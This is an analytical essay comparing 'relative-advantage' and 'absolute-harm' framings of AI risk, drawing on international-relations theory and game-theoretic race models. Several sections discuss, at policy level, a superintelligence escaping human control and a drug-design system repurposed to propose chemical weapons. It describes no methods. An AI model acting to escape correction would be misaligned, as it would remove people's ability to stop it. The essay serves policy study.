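# Relative Advantage and Absolute Harm: Two Framings of AI Risk and the Policies They Imply

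## Two accounts of what makes AI dangerous

In the relative-advantage framing, the main danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a shift in power towards a rival, so safety depends on who leads. In the absolute-harm framing, the main danger is a catastrophe that would harm everyone, whoever builds the system. Governments, AI companies and researchers draw on both framings, sometimes in the same speech, although the two often lead to opposite policies on exports, publication and the speed of development.

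AI models are programs whose abilities come from billions of numerical parameters, or weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in building them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI compete with them. Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning future AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government or company that controlled such a system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The opposite fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their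 interests.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew much the same distinction in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2021. His "competition" frame concerned who would benefit first from AI that automates scientific research, and his "caution" frame concerned whether developers would build it too fast or too recklessly. Karnofsky took both seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He thought that helping the good side beat the bad side stirs people more than avoiding an impersonal disaster does, and that speeding up one's own country's AI is lucrative and exciting work.

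### Would the danger remain if one's own side won?

The two framings differ on whether an AI system would still be dangerous if one's own side built it first, with the same abilities and safeguards. An argument belongs to the relative-advantage framing if the danger would go away, and to the absolute-harm framing if it would remain.

Keeping the safeguards fixed matters because many people want their own side to lead so that it can be careful without falling behind. They recommend competition, but the danger they have in mind could harm everyone.

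In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota list six security risks that came out of a workshop with Canadian officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Three are easy to classify with the test. A country may decline economically and militarily if it is slow to adopt AI in its economy, army or government, but this danger disappears for whichever country gets ahead. A superintelligence that escapes control threatens its makers along with everyone else; in that scenario, they write, "the AI is the enemy". Too much adoption could also gradually push people out of economic and political decisions, and a leading country would be as exposed to this as any other. The other three risks, tyranny, war and malicious use, are harder to classify.

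The answer to the test also depends on who applies it. An American victory would reassure Washington, but it is the outcome Beijing fears, so the relative danger moves from one country to the other without being reduced. Loss of control is the same danger from either government's point of view.

Much of the disagreement is about whether whoever builds a superintelligence first could control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think human control is highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives soon, and they include scenarios where it is controllable largely because some companies and policymakers are counting on that. Karnofsky also saw control as a central question, which he framed in terms of alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues the aims its makers intend. He wrote that people who thought alignment was very hard tended to favour caution, while those who thought it was easy, or that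 the worry was misguided, were often more interested in competition. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

### Who makes which argument

Both framings appeared in public statements over one weekend in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about the idea the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that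 winning would itself help with the risks, which is almost purely the relative-advantage framing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, combined the two framings. He wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but he did not want to lose the American edge.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had resigned over the risks and begun to campaign publicly, took the other side. He objected to building a mind at or above human level without understanding what it wants, an objection that applies to any builder. He called for the United States and China to slow down together. Organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have long raised similar concerns. Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) also put the risk of catastrophe at or above what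 they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

In public, the Chinese government tends to describe AI as a shared danger. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but he said a day later that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs (2026) noted in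 *Trump on superintelligence*. Calling for joint caution also suits a country that is behind, so these statements are weak evidence of which framing guides Chinese policy.

The laboratories are just as hard to classify. In February 2026, *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, treated AI as a force that will reshape the balance of power among nations. Seven months later, OpenAI's head endorsed a call to slow down.

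### What each framing seems to prescribe

The two accounts differ on policy toward proliferation, open weights and racing. Proliferation is the spread of AI capability, chips or models to more actors. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so anyone can run and alter them and nobody can recall them. Racing means speeding up development to reach a capability before a rival does. Its opposite, pacing, means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

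| Question | Relative-advantage framing | Absolute-harm framing |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Keep chips and models from the rival; supply allies | Limit dangerous capability everywhere, at home included |
| Open weights | Withhold any model the rival could use to catch up | Withhold any model that could help cause a catastrophe |
| Racing or slowing | Race | Slow down, jointly if possible |

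These entries are what we would expect from the definitions, and later sections test them against evidence. The last row has the most support in Karnofsky's account. He observed that people in the competition frame often favour maximum speed and adversarial foreign relations, while people in the caution frame want less haste and more cooperation. He also called the dichotomy a simplification. Someone whose main fear is misaligned AI might still want one country to move fast, so that it gains a lead and can then slow down.

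In the row on open weights, both columns list much the same policy for different reasons, so the policies could diverge if circumstances changed. If the rival already had an equally good model, the relative-advantage case for secrecy would weaken, but a terrorist could still misuse a published model.

### Three borderline cases

#### A permanent dictatorship

Suppose one government or company gains a superintelligence it can control and uses it to rule permanently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because humanity could not recover from it. The harm falls on nearly everyone, but it depends on who wins. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore vary who controls the superintelligence in their version of the scenario: the American or Chinese government, an American or Chinese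 company, or an international organisation.

Whether a victory by one's own side removes the danger depends on what "one's own side" means. It does if the term means a democratic country whose institutions hold, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that they would. If a faction controlled both the system and the armed forces, it could subdue its opponents at home, and the national victory would protect only that faction. They suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body ran the most powerful AI, because its member states would have real military power and could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to seize the system.

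The case therefore fits the relative-advantage framing if the speaker fears a particular regime, and the absolute-harm framing if the speaker would trust nobody with such power. Karnofsky came close to the second view when he considered which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group and could not name any he felt great about.

#### A war that the race causes

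Two powers with comparable AI systems might fight. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that rough parity between superintelligences could settle into a stable standoff, but they see a high risk of miscalculation before then. Systems weaker than superintelligence could also be destabilising. An advance that let one side find and neutralise the other's mobile nuclear weapons would undermine the threat of retaliation that deterrence depends on.

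Being ahead does not remove this danger and may increase it, since a country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike while it still can. Karnofsky likewise thought that coalitions that suspected each other of seeking permanent control might attack early to prevent it. War therefore counts as an absolute harm by the test, unless the lead is so large and sudden that no rival can fight back.

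However, relative-advantage thinking on both sides would cause such a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI race as pressure to deploy unsafe systems even though doing so is "in no one's best interest". Each government can reason sensibly about the other's lead and still help cause a disaster for both. The US and Chinese governments have recognised part of this problem. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

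#### Terrorist misuse of a widely available model

In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to show that some groups want mass death for its own sake, and they argue that AI could give such groups expertise they lack. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Making and delivering any of these weapons would still take much more work, but the experiment showed that a small change can make a useful system harmful.

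A terrorist with a copy of an American model is as dangerous as one with a copy of an equally capable Chinese model. This danger exists no matter who built the system first, so it belongs to the absolute-harm framing. It depends heavily on who holds a copy, however, and it grows as more actors get one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that when many actors have access, a single malicious one can be enough to cause harm, and a single research group that misjudges the risk can publish a model that all the others would have kept private.

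Most attacks would also fall far short of harming everyone. The clearest exception is an engineered pandemic, which can spread across the world before governments mount a defence. Governments that care mainly about national strength also have reason to fear such a pandemic, so both framings can support the same restrictions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend limiting the spread of the most dangerous systems, tightening access to tools for making biological material, and improving detection of new pathogens.

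### Views outside the two framings

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects both framings. In August 2026, he wrote for the Internet Governance Project that two narratives had driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might escape control and destroy humanity, so the world must slow down and act collectively. In the other, the United States is in a race with China and must develop AI as fast as it can. Mueller considers the two incompatible and finds it strange that so many of the main players want to believe both.

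Mueller's chief example is the summer of 2026, when the US government praised light regulation while claiming a role in reviewing new models before release. He criticizes Anthropic just as strongly. The company backed a July letter, signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies, that asked for an international effort to pace frontier development. It also wanted to deny China advanced chips, and it accused Chinese firms of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Mueller finds this incoherent because any international effort to slow AI would need China's participation.

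The charge is partly fair. A person can hold both fears, believing that a Chinese victory would be bad and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse. Acting on both is difficult because measures that weaken a rival make it harder to win that rival's cooperation. Mueller's account also gives an early reason to doubt the table. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter that July defending open weights as a source of American leadership, which is a relative-advantage argument for publishing weights.

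Mueller prefers a third narrative, in which AI is part of a global digital economy and market forces discipline it as they do any other industry. Chips, data and cloud services cross borders, users choose among American and Chinese products, and the gains spread beyond the country that made the technology. He would govern AI much as the world governs the internet. He describes his evidence for this narrative as scattered reports about how businesses use AI. Trade between two countries has also never ruled out conflict, and his own account includes a counterexample. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users worldwide.

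Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also adopt neither framing, but they expect far more from AI than Mueller does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a world-changing technology like electricity and the internet, not something like a separate species. The 2026 essay charts views of AI on two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the inertia of organisations.

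In this scheme, many chief executives of AI companies take AI's power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, whose main remedy is to slow the growth of capability. Other people recognize the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to shield them from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

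This position weakens the assumption, shared by both framings, that the decisive event is someone building a sufficiently powerful system. If organisations adopt AI slowly, being first to build it gives less power than proponents of the relative-advantage framing suppose, and society has more time to notice and correct mistakes than many who fear catastrophe expect. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they have less confidence in stopping proliferation or in alignment alone, and more in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm.

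The argument is stronger for hospitals and law firms than for attackers. A group that wants to release a pathogen or break into a power grid does not need to retrain a profession or satisfy a regulator, and it may act before the institutional reforms that would protect its victims are in place. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the risk that AI will automate its own research, and they plan to test for it regularly. If those tests showed rapid progress, there would be less time to build resilience, and the questions of who leads and how fast to go would matter again.

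## Theories of relative gain, common loss and duty

Scholars of international relations had a version of this dispute long before AI. Liberals, in that field's sense of the word, think governments pursue absolute gains, so a government will sign a trade deal that enriches its country, whatever the deal does for the other side. Realists think governments pursue relative gains and will refuse a profitable deal that strengthens a rival more. Both camps start from anarchy, which here means only that no authority above states can enforce their promises, but they disagree about how much cooperation it allows.

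### Grieco's function

Joseph Grieco gave the realist position its best-known formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). In his view, a state that cannot rely on anyone's promises must above all stop others from gaining on it in capability, so it will give up large benefits to avoid falling behind. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, restates the utility function that Grieco proposed for such a state:

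U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is the rival's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. A gap in the rival's favour lowers the state's utility, U, and a gap in the state's favour raises it. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its rival 14, while no deal leaves both at zero. At k = 0.5, the deal is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 to the first state, which accepts. At k = 3, it is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and the state refuses. The table compares this deal with two catastrophes. Its last column covers a pure rank-seeker, a state that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, so U = V − W.

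| Outcome (own payoff, rival's payoff) | k = 0.5 | k = 3 | Pure rank-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal (10, 14) | 8 | −2 | −4 |
| Equal catastrophe (−100, −100) | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Catastrophe that hurts the rival more (−60, −100) | −40 | 60 | 40 |

An equal catastrophe leaves no gap, so it is worth −100 at every value of k. Only the pure rank-seeker is indifferent between that catastrophe and no deal. It would even prefer the catastrophe to a deal that made both sides richer, a preference few people would defend. Concern for rank therefore does not by itself justify accepting a common catastrophe.

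This conclusion depends on the losses being equal. In the bottom row, a state with k = 3 would rather be ruined by a disaster than gain from a deal, because the disaster harms its rival even more. Human extinction would be an equal loss, but a war or an economic collapse might not be.

The value of k also affects how governments choose between risks. Suppose a state expects to win a race, with payoffs of 20 for itself and 0 for its rival, but racing carries some chance of the equal catastrophe. If holding back would give the rival 20 and the state 0, a state with k = 0.5 should race as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 31%. At k = 3, that threshold rises to about 78%. Suppose instead that both sides would hold back and get 10 each, and that each would have an even chance of winning a race. The relative gain from winning and the relative loss from losing then cancel out, so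 any chance of catastrophe makes restraint the better choice at every k. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the real disagreement between the two framings is over how likely a catastrophe is and whether restraint would hold back both sides or just one.

Lieshout's main criticism of Grieco leads to the same conclusion. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse to cooperate if its partner would gain more, but he did not consider what would happen without the agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty that favoured the rival could be worth signing if the alternative were a shared disaster. At k = 3, the deal in the table is worth −2, still much better than −100.

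Lieshout also found that the formula can be more lenient than Grieco's own rule. If a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60, the state should refuse under that rule. But at k = 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept.

### Why rank matters more in some situations

Grieco attributed states' sensitivity to gaps in gains to anarchy. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it instead to the constraints that states face. In Powell's model, a state cares only about its own payoff, but its partner may later turn a larger gain into military strength and attack. If states lose little by using force, the state has to worry about the gap, and it behaves as realists expect. If they lose a great deal, the partner has little use for its advantage and the two can cooperate. An essay on the website E-IR gives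 the same condition for cooperation.

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains Powell's approach by comparing it to economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market it is in. Realists and liberals instead assumed different preferences for states and argued about which were right, a question that evidence could not settle. Powell explains a government's concern for relative gains by its security environment, rather than assuming it.

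An advance in AI that undermined nuclear deterrence would make it less dangerous for states to use force. Small gaps in capability would then become frightening, and even a government that had never cared about its rank would have good reason to care. If nuclear retaliation remained certain, a lead in AI would be less threatening. Measures that keep retaliation secure might therefore make it easier to cooperate on AI safety, even though they don't make AI itself safer.

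Liberals often argue that two states can learn to cooperate if they face the same choice many times, because a state that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. Miller also points out that this argument fails if one side can eliminate the other, since there may be no next round. A decisive strategic advantage would give one side that ability, which is one reason a history of successful arms control may not reassure a government that expects superintelligence soon.

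Miller goes further than Powell and argues that all gains are relative in the disputes that matter. Two states that bargain over territory are dividing a fixed amount, so whatever one gets, the other loses. The argument fits part of the AI problem, because two governments could bargain in this way over how much computing power each must give up or how many inspectors each must admit. But neither government takes anything from the other by avoiding a catastrophe that would have killed both populations.

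Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. When two states make a deal that benefits both, one may fall behind the other, but both pull ahead of everyone else. Suppose a third state joins the earlier example with a payoff of zero, and W becomes the average payoff of the other two. W then falls from 14 to 7, and at k = 3 the deal is worth 19 instead of −2.

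The effect is weaker when a government fears one rival far more than the rest. In this example, a state with k = 3 would refuse the deal again if the main rival accounted for more than about 95% of its concern, and at k = 10 the threshold drops to about 79%. Since American and Chinese companies dominate frontier AI, Snidal's argument applies less well to Washington and Beijing. When the three scholars debated the models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about gaps.

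A shared hazard gets worse with more players, since any of them could cause the disaster and each would prefer that the others take the precautions. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's result fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be a public good. The claim rests on the researcher's own master's dissertation, so it deserves little weight, but free riding is a familiar problem.

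### The security dilemma

Two states can also end up in an arms race even when neither wants to overtake the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained this with a hunting story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to leave as well. An arms race of this kind is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer joint restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.

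In the security dilemma, a concept from international politics, the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. Governments may not notice that restraint is possible. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building but, as Jervis pointed out, left out the possibility that neither country would build.

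The more a state would lose by holding back when its rival does not, the stronger the dilemma. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A state that could survive misjudging its rival can wait and see what the rival does. Beliefs about decisive strategic advantage have the same role in AI policy, because a government that expects the first superintelligence to give its builder such an advantage will not think it can safely wait.

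Two features of military technology also matter. One is whether attack is easier than defence, and the other is whether a state can arm for defence without looking as if it were preparing to attack. Jervis combined them into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states have reason to strike first | A security dilemma remains, but states can be safe together |
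| **Defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

As a weapon, AI probably belongs in the top row. A government can use a model that finds flaws in software to repair its own networks or to break into another country's, and an inspector could not tell from the model which use was intended. It is harder to say which column AI belongs in. Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent. Neither superpower could defend its cities, but each could be sure of retaliating, and Jervis thought this had much the same stabilising effect as a strong defence.

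The comparison is less helpful for loss of control. Missiles do most of their damage when someone fires them, so two countries can each keep a large arsenal for decades. A superintelligence that might escape control is dangerous as soon as someone builds it, whatever its purpose, so distinguishing defensive systems from offensive ones would not remove the risk.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that in a model of rivalry that includes risks such as misalignment, the shared hazard could push governments to cooperate. But Jervis noted that one side can also use the other's fear of disaster as leverage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both dread a crash, so the driver who seems more willing to risk one can force the other to give way. A government that talked only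 about catastrophe could end up making all the concessions.

AI differs from Chicken, where one driver can prevent the crash by swerving. If either country could lose control of a superintelligence on its own, one country's restraint would not make it safe, and it would have reason to insist that both hold back. This is closer to the stag hunt, where inspection can help because each side will cooperate if it can see the other doing so. Jervis also recommended dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. He did not think understanding the dilemma was enough to solve it. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the danger of provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

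### What leaders owe to their own citizens and to everyone else

These theories concern what governments do, or would do if they were rational. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a RAND Corporation paper, Cibralic (2026) considers the ethical question of what leaders owe and to whom. She uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reason. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. Suffering is bad, for example, so everyone has a reason to reduce it. An agent-relative reason depends on who has it. Parents, for example, have a reason to look after their own children that strangers do not share.

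National leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, and Cibralic argues that transformative AI also obliges them to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Nagel thought both kinds of reason were legitimate and that reasoning could not remove the tension between them.

The two duties often require the same action, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill a leader's own citizens too. They diverge when a strategy would benefit one nation but put the whole world at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a president who counted only American lives would ignore most of the lives at risk.

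Cibralic proposes that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should favour their own country only within that limit. She sets this limit instead of giving each conflicting duty a weight. In terms of Grieco's function, a leader would first discard every strategy with too high a risk of catastrophe and then compare V and W among the rest. Greater concern for rank could then no longer justify a greater risk, as it did in the earlier example when it raised the tolerable risk from 31% to 78%.

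Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, because a rule that allowed none would probably forbid every available strategy. The more serious objection is that holding back may also risk catastrophe. *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. A strict limit on catastrophic risk would seem to rule out the threat, but giving up the threat could make the attack more likely.

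A government that expects a reckless rival to build superintelligence could defend racing as a duty to prevent catastrophe. If that duty is agent-neutral, it concerns the total risk to humanity, whoever creates it. A leader who sincerely believed that racing would lower the total risk could then claim to be fulfilling the duty.

However, Kavka's nation never has to carry out its threat if deterrence works. A government that wins an AI race has to build the dangerous system, so it runs the risk even when its strategy succeeds. To defend racing on these grounds, it would need good evidence that its system would be safer than its rival's and that its haste would not make the rival more reckless.

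## Formal models of an AI race

Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how a rival will respond to haste or restraint. In most models of an AI race, two states each choose between speed and caution. Researchers then look for stable outcomes, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. An agreement to hold back needs enforcement, because each side gains by cheating even if the other keeps its word. In a trust dilemma, such as Rousseau's stag hunt, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and the obstacle to restraint is that neither side is sure the other will hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race to superintelligence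 is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

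A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from this formula and its counterparts for better-informed teams, with μ = 1.

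| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the danger in this model. But extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be skilled enough to win while being cautious. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting the industry moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

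Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. At e = 0.5 public knowledge is safer, but with two fully hostile teams and μ = 3 the risk is about 30% when everyone's capability is public and 15% when each team knows only its own.

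In that model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, while at very high m even the slightest lead is enough to win. Cutting corners helps a state only if it changes who wins, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

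Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's strength. When they do, states take fewer risks if they are far apart but cut corners if they are closely matched. In a less decisive race, the first effect is stronger, so openness lowers the risk. For one set of values (hostility of 0.9 and μ = 1.44), openness raises the risk once m passes about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will work, but can do harm near the end of development. They also warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can raise the risk by leading states to believe they could win with a little less caution.

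### When joint restraint becomes stable

In these models each race settles at a single level of danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. Each country chooses between just two options, a baseline or an accelerated programme, and this can produce two stable outcomes instead of one.

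The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same programme, their chances are even. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, which stands for the expected damage from misuse, loss of control or war. The extra value of accelerating alone is therefore

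(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2. If both countries are cautious, each gets 5. A country that accelerates alone gets 8 − c, which is 3 more than under joint caution before subtracting the harm c. It gets 6 at c = 2, so restraint collapses, but only 4 at c = 4, so restraint can hold. If its rival is already accelerating, however, a country gets 5 − c by accelerating too and 2 − c by staying at the baseline. It accelerates however large c is, because one accelerating country already exposes both to the full harm.

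That last result depends on how two countries' risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this for AI that improves itself. We can reproduce its results by supposing that a developer gains 1 from going ahead and imposes a harm r on everyone, itself included. If the risks add up and r = 3/4, a developer that goes ahead alone has a net gain of 1/4, but if both go ahead, each loses 1/2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, neither should go ahead, whatever the other does. If a second developer adds no further risk, r = 3/2 instead gives a trust dilemma, because a developer is better off going ahead only if its rival does too. Real risks probably combine in a way that lies between these extremes.

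A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler test. It assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. Building alone brings either victory or doom, so it is worth doing only if the chance of doom is low enough. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at 50% if doom is only as bad as victory is good.

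How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this crossover, because neither state loses if both pause. This is a good reply to the claim that fear of Chinese victory makes restraint irrational. But the fear still matters in practice, because the worse it is to pause alone, the more assurance a government will want before it pauses.

Countries also make these choices repeatedly. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, each round may produce AGI, and ordinary AI brings some return in the meantime. In the earlier case with c = 2, accelerating alone gains 1 more than joint caution if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds as long as a cautious country earns at least about 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than a lone accelerator would. If the chance is 50%, that margin must be at least 1. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain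 when governments think AGI is near. Countries can also threaten to accelerate forever after any cheating, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. Their model has five variables:

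- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states suffer it, whoever wins.
- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.
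- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A winner that raced therefore has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe.

The expected payoff to state i, with rival j, is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

If both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant. Racing against a state that has paused gives the racer an extra 0.15 of capability. At parity, with σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to about 82% and lowers the other state's to about 18%.

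Now let W = 1. If both states pause, each gets 0.5. If only one pauses, the state that races gets 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. Above this value, which we can call the cooperation threshold, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses beside a racing rival gets 0.182 − 0.123C, since it will probably lose but would be safe if it won. Pausing alone becomes the better choice only when C exceeds about 8.9, the unilateral threshold. This calculation starts from the payoff function because an intermediate line in the preprint's appendix does not follow from it. Taken literally, that line would make a state pause even if catastrophe cost nothing. The correct step is

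Pˢ(1 − s)C ≥ (P − Pˢ)sW − Pˢ(1 − s)

where P is the state's chance of winning if both race and Pˢ is its chance if it alone pauses. This leads to the final formula that the preprint gives, so its conclusions stand.

The next table shows a state's payoffs at three values of C.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
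| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Name of the world | Preemption | Trust | Harmony |

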